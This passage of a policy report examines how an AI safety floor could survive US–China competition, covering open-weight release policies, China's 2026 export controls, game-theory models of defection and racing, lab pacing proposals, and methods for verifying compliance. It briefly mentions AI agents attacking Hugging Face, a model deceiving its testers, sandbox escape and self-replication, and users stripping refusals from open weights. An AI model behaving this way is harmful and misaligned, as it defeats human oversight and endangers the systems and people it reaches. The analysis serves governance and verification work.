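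This was a sensible use of the delay. A flaw that defenders have repaired is no longer useful to an attacker with GLM-5.3. But Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user complains that the new model refuses more requests than its predecessor, which might reflect stronger safety training. But this is one person's experience, and anyone who dislikes the refusals can try to remove them.

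A staged release doesn't oblige a developer to withhold a model's weights unless the process can end without publishing them. Z.ai has published no thresholds that would have made it stop a release.

**Hosted access only** keeps the weights on the developer's servers. This lets the developer monitor use and withdraw the model, but it sacrifices independent testing. Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8 (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), and closed its flagship again with Qwen4-Max. Webster thinks the first closure was most likely a business decision, since Alibaba is a large cloud provider with the computers to serve its own customers. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that technicians at Moonshot told an analyst that the research team preferred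 open release, while the marketing team wanted the revenue from a closed model. A closed model is therefore not evidence of a safety policy, since a company that closes one model for commercial reasons can open the next for the same reasons.

With **tiers by capability**, a developer decides whether to release a model's weights based on its test results. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing the weights only when there is credible evidence that the model's risks are under control. A developer might release a weak model immediately and a stronger one in stages. If a model can guide an amateur through making a virus, the developer might keep it on its own servers or not offer it at all.

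Tiers are the best fit for a safety floor. Most models would fall in the lowest tier, so Chinese companies could keep the openness that wins them customers for all but the few dangerous models. It is difficult to set the boundaries between tiers and to make sure that a developer doesn't test only what it expects to pass.

### Chinese proposals for tiers

Several Chinese scholars have reached a similar conclusion. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May 2026 at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court. It has three tiers:

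1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would go through a filing process.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
3. Developers would in principle not open core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could help find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The first criterion could be used in a safety floor unchanged, but the second is too broad because GLM-5.3 and many weaker models can find some vulnerabilities. A workable rule would need thresholds for how serious the vulnerabilities are and how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have.

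These proposals are not law, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to ordinary audiences, which suggests the idea has some official support. Lawfare predicts that Chinese regulators will eventually restrain the release of very capable models, because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party.

Webster, who is more cautious, argues that Beijing can stop a release whenever it wants, so officials must have considered the risks of GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. They may also expect American developers to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to block an upcoming release. That would work only if the American developers noticed the danger and reported it, and it would do little about a danger that appeared first in a Chinese laboratory.

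### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (Announcement 48). Twenty-three of them concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026), a Beijing law firm's close reading of the draft, counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among those 23.

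For large models, the licence requirement covers the weights, source code and other core technology. A model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It is among the world's leading models, which Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains as a place in the top ten of a Chinese or international ranking.

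K3 is large enough to meet the first condition. GLM-5.3 is not, with only about 750 billion parameters, although Interconnects reports that it beats K3 on many benchmarks. The draft could still cover GLM-5.3 through the ranking. This is a strength of the draft, because size alone is a poor guide to what a model can do.

The bans include AI for generating malicious code. This entry is probably about software that behaves like a computer virus, and might not apply to a general model that escapes its operators. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes it as technology for malicious code that evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville describes it as covering the ability to escape sandboxes and self-replicate, which sounds like loss of control but would also fit a virus.

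The draft has large exceptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source releases could receive automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville says the key question is whether this will be little more than paperwork or a new form of control. *AI Safety in China* says in a headline that the controls are not the end of open weights.

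Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. The rest of the rules were still in draft on 20 November. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says that licensing model weights for use abroad requires registration. Publishing weights under an open licence could be read as licensing them to the whole world, but the law firm Akin noted on 20 November that the scope of registration remained unsettled.

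The commerce ministry says the controls are for safety. Its spokesperson cited the risk that non-state groups could attack critical infrastructure and said the measures would help "ensure that AI remains under human control". The ban on attack tools supports this explanation.

But the list also covers chip designs, computing clusters, translation systems and technology for making solar panels. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that in recent years the catalogue has mostly contained technologies that give China leverage because other countries depend on them. Selling a company to a foreign owner also triggers registration, a rule that serves much more to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands than to prevent accidents.

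The controls therefore serve both purposes, but industrial policy and national security explain more of the details than AI safety does. The conditions for large models measure size, computing power and rank, and a harmless model could meet all three. More importantly, the controls apply only to exports, so a Chinese company could train a model that deceives its testers and use it in China without applying for an export licence.

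Even so, the licences could become useful for a safety floor because they would require an official to approve the public release of a frontier model's weights, which the filing system doesn't clearly do. The ministries could make automatic licences conditional on an independent laboratory's report on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. If they grant licences without asking about such tests, the system will do little for safety. The first refusal will also be informative, especially if the ministries say whether they considered the model too dangerous or too valuable to release.

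### The case for openness and the reply

The best safety argument for open weights is that outsiders can scrutinize the models. Foreign governments could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro thoroughly, whereas a closed Chinese model would leave them more dependent on its developer. Open weights also help defenders, who can run a model privately and adapt it. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after the attack by OpenAI's agents.

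Access to the weights matters to many people besides security researchers. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. For a hospital in Kenya or a small company in India, a free model that no foreign supplier can switch off is a serious advantage. China also benefits. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt these models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

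Releasing weights also helps Chinese developers cope with American chip controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched K3 because it couldn't keep up with demand. Once it published the weights, cloud companies elsewhere could serve K3 on their own chips. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to an open model, which makes it easier to do without Nvidia.

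Most of these benefits don't require publishing every model immediately. A developer could give the weights to AISI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other testers in advance, then publish them if the results were good. That would provide much of the scrutiny while there was still time to act on it. Hospitals and small companies can usually manage with a model that doesn't help with making weapons.

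The argument from chip controls is harder to answer because it explains why withholding weights would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. OpenAI can keep a model closed and still serve its customers, but Moonshot might lose many of its own. Chinese companies would see a floor that ignored this as a rule written to benefit their competitors. They have some reason to be suspicious, as Lawfare relays a claim that every few months leading American laboratories or their allies lobby Washington to ban open-weight models. Tiers would reduce the harm to Chinese developers by applying only to the most dangerous models, but they wouldn't eliminate it.

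Some people doubt that open weights are dangerous. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. Webster points out that an attacker needs skill and resources as well as a model. These arguments are more reassuring about large campaigns than small ones. AISI's figures suggest that a criminal could attempt an attack on a company's network for less than $50, and could afford many failed attempts.

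The case for publishing K3 was strong enough because it trailed the leading models by so much. The case would be much weaker for an open model that could take over a target as reliably as the best closed models, because defenders would have no way to limit who used it. If a Chinese developer publishes such a model without first having it independently tested, and Beijing licenses it automatically, neither the company's promises nor the export controls will have provided a safety floor.

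## Whether defection abroad undoes a floor at home

An American safety floor could probably survive Chinese defection if it delayed each new model by only a few weeks, but probably not if it slowed American developers for years. Its survival depends mainly on how much ground the United States loses to China, and on whether Chinese developers slow down when American developers do.

### Repeal at home and disaster from abroad

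People who say that an American floor is useless without China may expect Congress or the companies to abandon it once Chinese developers get ahead by ignoring it. Or they may expect the floor to stay in place while a Chinese model causes a catastrophe anyway.

These fears call for different remedies. Making the floor less burdensome or lengthening the American lead would help prevent repeal, but neither would make a Chinese laboratory safer. The danger that a careless developer in Hangzhou might lose control of a model is not by itself a reason for repeal, because a second careless developer in California would make a catastrophe more likely.

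If a Chinese developer secretly skips its tests, Americans are in more danger than they know, but they have no reason to repeal their own floor. If Americans wrongly suspect a Chinese developer of skipping tests, they may repeal it.

### A two-country model

A simple model shows when defection abroad should lead to repeal. Two countries each decide whether to keep the floor or cut it. Each cut adds p to the chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose L, so it raises each country's expected loss by pL. If only one country cuts, it also gains g, for example in sales or military power, and the other loses s. If both cut, neither gains on the other, and the only effect is the added danger.

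| Payoff to one country | The other keeps | The other cuts |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps | 0 | −s − pL |
| It cuts | g − pL | −2pL |

If the other country keeps the floor, keeping pays 0 and cutting pays g − pL, so keeping is better when pL is greater than g. If the other country cuts, keeping pays −s − pL and cutting pays −2pL, so keeping is better when pL is greater than s. This gives four cases:

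| Size of pL | Best choice if the other keeps | Best choice if the other cuts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both g and s | Keep | Keep | Both keep, whether or not they trust each other |
| Above g, below s | Keep | Cut | Both keep if each trusts the other to; otherwise both cut |
| Below both g and s | Cut | Cut | A prisoner's dilemma: both cut, though both would be better off keeping |
| Above s, below g | Cut | Keep | One keeps and the other cuts |

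Foreign defection is therefore a reason for repeal only when s is greater than pL. The harm from the foreign cut doesn't affect the choice, because the careful country suffers it either way. Suppose p is 5% and L is 100, so that pL is 5. The added chance of catastrophe is 5% if only China cuts and about 10% if the United States cuts too, so keeping the American floor would still remove about half of the added danger.

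Different parts of a floor can fall into different cases. For written thresholds, s is tiny, so a country can require them whatever its rivals do, but s is much larger for the duty to hold back a finished model. A country under pressure may therefore drop that duty, which is the most important part of the floor, and keep requirements such as written thresholds.

A government's actions also depend on what it believes about these quantities. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes this thinks s is enormous, and will want to cut unless the danger is also enormous.

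### How likely detection has to be

If pL = 5 and g = s = 8, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 0 if both keep the floor and −10 if both cut it, but a country that cuts alone gets 8 − 5 = 3, so each is tempted to cheat.

Now suppose that a country caught cheating faces a penalty of 10. If the chance of detection is d, cheating yields 3 − 10d on average, which is negative when d exceeds 30%. In general, the chance of detection must exceed (g − pL) divided by the penalty. Because g and s are equal here, a chance above 30% also makes keeping the better choice when the other country cheats, provided that the penalty still applies.

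These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and the result is sensitive to them. The chance of detection would have to exceed 70% if g were 12, but only 10% if g were 6. A penalty of 20 would halve the original requirement to 15%. With a penalty of less than 3, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

The other country can penalize cheating without a fine or sanction, by dropping its own floor for one round. The cheat then gets −10 in that round instead of 0, which is a penalty of exactly 10. The threat of repeal can therefore help keep a floor in place, but it is dangerous because a false alarm would leave both countries 10 worse off when neither had cheated.

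### How long a lead lasts

A leading country can delay its releases somewhat for safety before its rival catches up. Suppose that American developers are 17 weeks ahead, about the four months by which the best open models lag, and that a floor adds three weeks to each release cycle. If Chinese developers don't slow down, the lead shrinks to two weeks after five cycles and runs out during the sixth. If each cycle also includes eight weeks of ordinary work, the lead would last a little over a year.

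The assumption that Chinese developers don't slow down is doubtful, because they learn a great deal from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

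If the follower slows down with the leader, the lead lasts longer:

| Part of each three-week delay that also slows the follower | Lead lost per cycle | When a 17-week lead runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 weeks | Sixth cycle |
| One week | 2 weeks | Ninth cycle |
| Two weeks | 1 week | End of the 17th cycle |
| All three weeks | None | Never |

Which row is closest to the truth depends on the kind of floor. ChinaTalk concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the real gap, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. Limits on American companies' computing power or on their use of AI in research would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each improvement in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If the next step took ten times as much, a developer that gave up half its computing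 power would fall back only about a third of a step.

Release delays, however, don't limit what a company does with its new model internally. They also don't stop Chinese companies from following the leader by stealing secrets, reading researchers' blog posts or hiring people who know what works. And a follower that has nearly caught up has less left to copy, so its past dependence on the leader is an uncertain guide to what it could do on its own.

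mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar case for acting without China. The essay argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and that the need for a global agreement rests on the idea that China would otherwise overtake it. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, that idea is much weaker.

But a country that does fall behind may become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this. The experiment's setting was artificial, so it can't show how Beijing or Washington would react, but it gives a reason to expect the pressure for repeal to grow as the lead shrinks, well before it is gone.

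### What published models assume

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). Several teams compete to build a transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level equals the probability of avoiding a disaster, in which everybody gets a payoff of 0.

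Armstrong and colleagues' model includes enmity, a measure of how much a team dislikes losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 1 minus the enmity if another team does. At an enmity of 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety can be worked out from the follower's choice:

1. The leader is ahead in capability by D and chooses safety level x.
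2. The follower can just overtake it by choosing a safety level slightly below x − D. Its expected payoff is then about x − D.
3. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects x multiplied by 1 minus the enmity.
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when x times the enmity is greater than D. To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than D divided by the enmity.

A leader that is ahead by 0.25 and faces an enmity of 1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would let it maintain a safety level of 0.5, which would lower the chance of disaster to 50%.

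This result supports the argument that American developers should lengthen their lead before they slow down, but it depends on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything and that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If followers slow down when the leader does, the leader can be safer than the formula allows.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. But in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager conclude that such information can reduce the danger if it shows that one side is far ahead, since both then have less reason to cut corners, and can increase it if it shows that the race is close. Both papers are about information on a rival's capabilities, not on whether the rival keeps the floor. An inspector who could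 confirm that a Chinese developer had done its tests, without revealing how good its model was, would avoid much of this problem.

Models also differ on who suffers from carelessness. In *To regulate or not* (2019), taking care lowers a player's payoff and slows its development, while the risk of disaster falls only on careless players. If the two-country model is changed so that only the careless country bears this risk, the careful country is no longer exposed to a disaster from abroad. But its reasons for keeping or cutting its own floor stay the same, because the harm from the other country's cut never affected that choice.

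The result depends much more on the two-country model's assumption that a second cut adds as much danger as the first. Suppose instead that one country's cut creates all the danger and a second adds none. If China has already cut its floor, the United States gets −s − pL by keeping its own and −pL by cutting it. Cutting is better by s, however large the catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which the winner's advantage makes the players race as if the shared risk didn't exist.

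This assumption seems too pessimistic for the dangers a floor is meant to reduce. Two careless developers can have two separate accidents, as two badly run chemical plants can. The assumption fits better if a single superintelligent system would determine the outcome and either country would build it just as dangerously.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In the two-country model, self-interest favors keeping the floor only if the danger is large enough. Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, half of it from each country. With the other numbers from the example above, pL would be 7.5, just below the 8 that each gains by cutting alone. At a total risk of 17%, pL would be 8.5 and both would keep the floor without any enforcement. These numbers are also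 invented, but they show how a small disagreement about the risk can reverse the conclusion.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the prisoner's dilemma framing more directly. It accepts that supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they overestimate what a winner would gain and forget that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. In the two-country model, g and s would then be smaller, and one country's choice would affect the other's.

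Companies may keep going even when trust would be enough to make them all stop. Each would stop if its rivals did, but none can see clearly whether they have. Each may therefore continue in the hope that another will give up first, although all of them would prefer that everybody stopped.

### What Western developers have done

Western developers have made their own safety commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards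 were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

These clauses are good evidence that companies fear being the only careful one. They are weaker evidence about China, because OpenAI's clause covers any frontier developer, so an American rival could trigger it just as easily.

Employees have also asked for joint action. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument that no single company or country can slow down alone. The employees did not ask for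 a pause. According to Fortune (2026), they said the world lacks the technical and governance tools for pacing.

That makes the letter a call to prepare, so someone can sign it while believing that companies should continue at full speed until the tools exist.

Anthropic's chief executive was more specific two months later. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

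- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

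The embedded evaluators would burden a company much less than a slowdown, so the two-country model would predict that a company could introduce them alone. Anthropic has since begun working with some. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that companies are giving the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even a precaution with a small burden is evidently harder to keep when it exposes information competitors would want.

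Amodei makes the larger slowdown conditional on China. Kumari reports that he thinks American companies can slow down only within their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise move ahead. Amodei therefore wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, to provide "the breathing room we need" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). His conclusion resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a longer lead allows more safety.

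Amodei says that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but ChinaTalk estimates the entire lead over Chinese developers at six or seven months. Amodei's plan would therefore need either Chinese developers to slow down as well, or controls on chips and other technology to lengthen the lead first.

According to Kumari, Amodei says that an agreement with China needs either strong verification or a scope so limited that breaking it wouldn't give one side an existential military advantage. In the two-country model, the first option raises d and the second lowers g. A ban on a few dangerous uses might need little checking because a country that cheated would gain little. Amodei expects a broad limit on the speed of AI development to be much harder, since the incentive to defect could be enormous.

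*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes American legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. It still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Amodei's willingness to start with an American law suggests that he considers the American lead long enough for at least some of these measures.

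Washington has already slowed American AI companies without first reaching an agreement with Beijing or waiting for Chinese companies to accept similar delays. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These delays were short and the companies had little choice, so they don't show that a permanent floor would survive.

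### Acting first, waiting, and domestic rivalry

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to act first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume the work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

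This plan makes most sense if China would keep to a safety floor as long as it trusted the United States to do the same. An American pause would then remove China's main reason to race. If China would rather go below the floor whatever the United States did, the pause would give it time to catch up. Lifland's fallback limits the resulting loss of the American lead but can't eliminate it. He and Amodei disagree partly about how long safety research will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China.

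The argument in ChinaTalk for acting first is more modest. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones, the United States may not need an agreement to regulate its own companies. This is more persuasive for a delay of a few weeks per model than for a pause of many years, which would give Chinese developers plenty of time to learn to work without a leader to follow.

Trump is among those who would wait, because he doesn't want to risk the American lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei himself called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

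Building a longer lead before slowing down has risks. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't produce more drones or factories. Bauschard also warns that China could respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting against Taiwan or American interests while it still can. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) expects China to reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A longer lead may therefore help American companies be careful while making it harder for China to agree to join them.

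Others think the main problem is at home. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a handful of lightly regulated companies that are racing for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic, which is calling for a slower pace, is currently winning that race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise describes American laboratories that see a growing need to slow down but can't risk doing it alone.

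If they are right, a national law could solve much of the problem without China's help. Suppose an American company loses 8 if it alone tests its models, with 6 going to American rivals and 2 to Chinese ones. A law requiring every American company to run the same tests would remove the loss of 6. The country would still lose 2 to China, but it would gain 5 from the reduced danger, so it should keep the law even if China did nothing. If the company instead lost 6 to Chinese rivals, the country's loss would exceed its gain, and pressure to repeal the law would be hard to resist.

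ChinaTalk argues that revenue lost by American companies wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones, though nobody knows how much would. If little of it did, that would favour a domestic floor. Violations would also be easier to detect and punish under American law than under any foreign agreement, since a court can order an American company to hand over its test records and fine it if it lied.

For tests that take a few weeks, the case for starting at home is therefore stronger than the case for waiting. But a U.S. law would do nothing about a Chinese developer that trains a dangerous model and conceals its test results. To address that risk, the United States would need China to comply with the floor too, and would need a way to check whether it did.

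## Verifying a floor across the border

Either country could hide a skipped safety test from the other much more easily than a frontier training run. The training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, whereas the test may need only a small team and a few racks of computers. Mutual verification, in which each side can check for itself that the other keeps the floor, is therefore most realistic for rules about very large amounts of computing, but most of a safety floor consists of other rules.

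### What each part of a floor leaves behind

A verifier needs evidence of what a developer did, and the six parts of a minimal floor differ greatly in the evidence they leave outside the company.

| Part of the floor | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control | A report, if the developer publishes one; otherwise almost nothing |
| Written thresholds | The document, if the developer publishes it, but not whether anyone follows it |
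| Duty to hold back | Any public release; further training, if it needs many chips; hardly any internal use |
| Security of weights | Nothing, unless a thief uses or sells the stolen model |
| Monitoring of internal use | Nothing |
| Incident reports | The damage, if an incident reaches another organisation's computers; nothing if it stays inside the company |

Outsiders can also test a model once its developer has released it, but that doesn't show what the developer did beforehand.

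MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a longer report on verification lists three things that countries would want to know about each other: where the AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. Each is harder to find out than the one before. A satellite can help find the chips, but learning how people use them generally requires access to the data centre, and learning what an unreleased model can do requires access to the model.

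Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four checks:

- The country's declarations about its computing are accurate.
- The declared activities comply with the rules.
- Nobody uses the declared data centres for anything else on a large scale.
- The country has no large hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so a set of checks gives roughly as much protection as its weakest one. Baker and colleagues also limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which excludes most safety testing.

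### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, five times the threshold in China's draft export controls, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. That is 40% of the peak speed that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses for Nvidia's H100. Chips run below their peak speed in real training because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

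Dividing the first number by the second gives 1.25 × 10¹² seconds of work for a single chip, or about 14.5 million chip-days. The developer could finish the run in about 145 days with 100,000 chips, but would need nearly four years with 10,000, and by then the model would be out of date.

A project with 100,000 chips is hard to conceal. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 70 megawatts, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes use. Somebody also has to make, ship, house and cool the chips.

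Now suppose the developer should have tested the model on 1,000 chips for two weeks, and didn't. The missing work comes to 14,000 chip-days, about 0.1% of the training run. No satellite or power meter would show its absence, especially since the company would probably use the chips for something else.

But training runs will become easier to hide. If chips were three times as fast, the 145-day run would need about 33,000 of them, and better algorithms would reduce the number further. A developer can also make a model more dangerous without repeating the largest stage of training, as Z.ai did when it made GLM-5.3 better at hacking. A rule that applied only to very large training runs might not cover such an improvement.

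### Watching from outside

Satellite images and energy data are the least intrusive evidence, because a country can collect much of it without the other country's permission. Analysts look for large buildings with heavy cooling equipment, use infrared images to find waste heat, and compare the results with the other country's list of data centres. They can also estimate how much computing a site does from how much electricity it uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cautions that such estimates may catch only large violations.

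An undeclared site with 100,000 chips would probably attract attention. But a picture of the building can't show whether the chips inside are training a model, serving customers or forecasting the weather, and several small sites are harder to find than one large one.

Satellite monitoring exposes little beyond the location and size of a site. China might still object that a list of its data centres would double as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Satellite monitoring is also ready now. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses it to evaluate what governments say about their nuclear activities, and a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial images to find new tunnelling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

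Chip sales records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where to look for them. An inspectorate would add up the chips that manufacturers and customs offices recorded as going to a country, then subtract those in declared data centres. If the records showed 500,000 chips and the data centres held 420,000, the country would have to account for the other 80,000. That many chips could complete the secret training run described above in about six months.

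These records are much better for imported chips than for Chinese ones. A Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre never passes through foreign customs, so inspectors would need the factory's own records. Inspectors would also have trouble tracing older chips. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them.

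A chipmaker's sales records show who its customers are and how much they buy. This information is commercially sensitive, but it doesn't help anyone copy a model. Governments already do some of this work. Under the American Blue Lantern programme, officials check buyers of exported defence equipment before and after shipment. Tracking every AI chip from factory to scrapyard would be a much larger job, and neither the United States nor China does it yet.

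Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could reveal a skipped test as well as a hidden data centre, because somebody in the company knows the test never happened. Agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the other government's agreement. A formal whistleblower programme needs that agreement but could work better. Under such a programme, employees would see what their company had declared, meet inspectors regularly in private, and be protected if they reported a false declaration.

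Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Financial rewards may encourage witnesses to come forward. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Wasil and colleagues cite a case against Merrill Lynch in which three people shared $83 million.

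But few people may know about a skipped test, and those who do may be loyal or afraid. An engineer in Hangzhou who told foreign inspectors about an unreleased model could hardly rely on a reward offered in Washington. Beijing would have to make such reports legal and refrain from punishing the engineer. As AI takes over more of AI development, there will also be fewer people to report anything.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence the quickest methods to introduce, since they need no new technology. It is unclear how often these methods would catch cheating. Employees know a company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors interviewing them would have to keep to a narrow list of questions approved by both governments.

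### Going inside the data centre

Next, each country would declare its large data centres and let inspectors visit. The inspectors would choose sites at random, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, and look for rooms that don't appear on the plans. Cameras and seals could show whether anyone had moved the chips between visits.

Inspections would catch a developer that had more chips than it declared, or that had sent some elsewhere, but they wouldn't show what the chips had been computing. Inspectors might also see things unrelated to the agreement, which is why *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) advises governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. Inspectors could count chips with existing tools, so the main obstacle is getting permission to inspect.

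To learn what the chips did, inspectors need records of their work. Shavit proposes a system in which the chips produce these themselves:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip computes a short fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, and saves it. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.
2. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and collect the fingerprints.
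3. For each fingerprint, the developer has to supply a record of the training run that produced it.
4. Inspectors check that the record is genuine and that the run complied with the rules.

The sample can be small. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 100,000 of them for a prohibited run. If each chip used in the run saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. A chip chosen at random from the million then has a 10% × 95% = 9.5% chance of holding evidence. If *q* is that chance, inspectors would need to examine ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − *q*) chips, or 24, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one piece of evidence. If the run used only 10,000 chips, they would need to examine 242.

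A country with fewer chips is easier to check, because a large training run has to use a greater share of them. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁶ calculations takes about 60 samples a year if the owner has 100,000 chips, and about 6,000 if it has ten million. American inspectors in China might therefore have less to do than Chinese inspectors in the United States. Shavit also estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ calculations anywhere in the world, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

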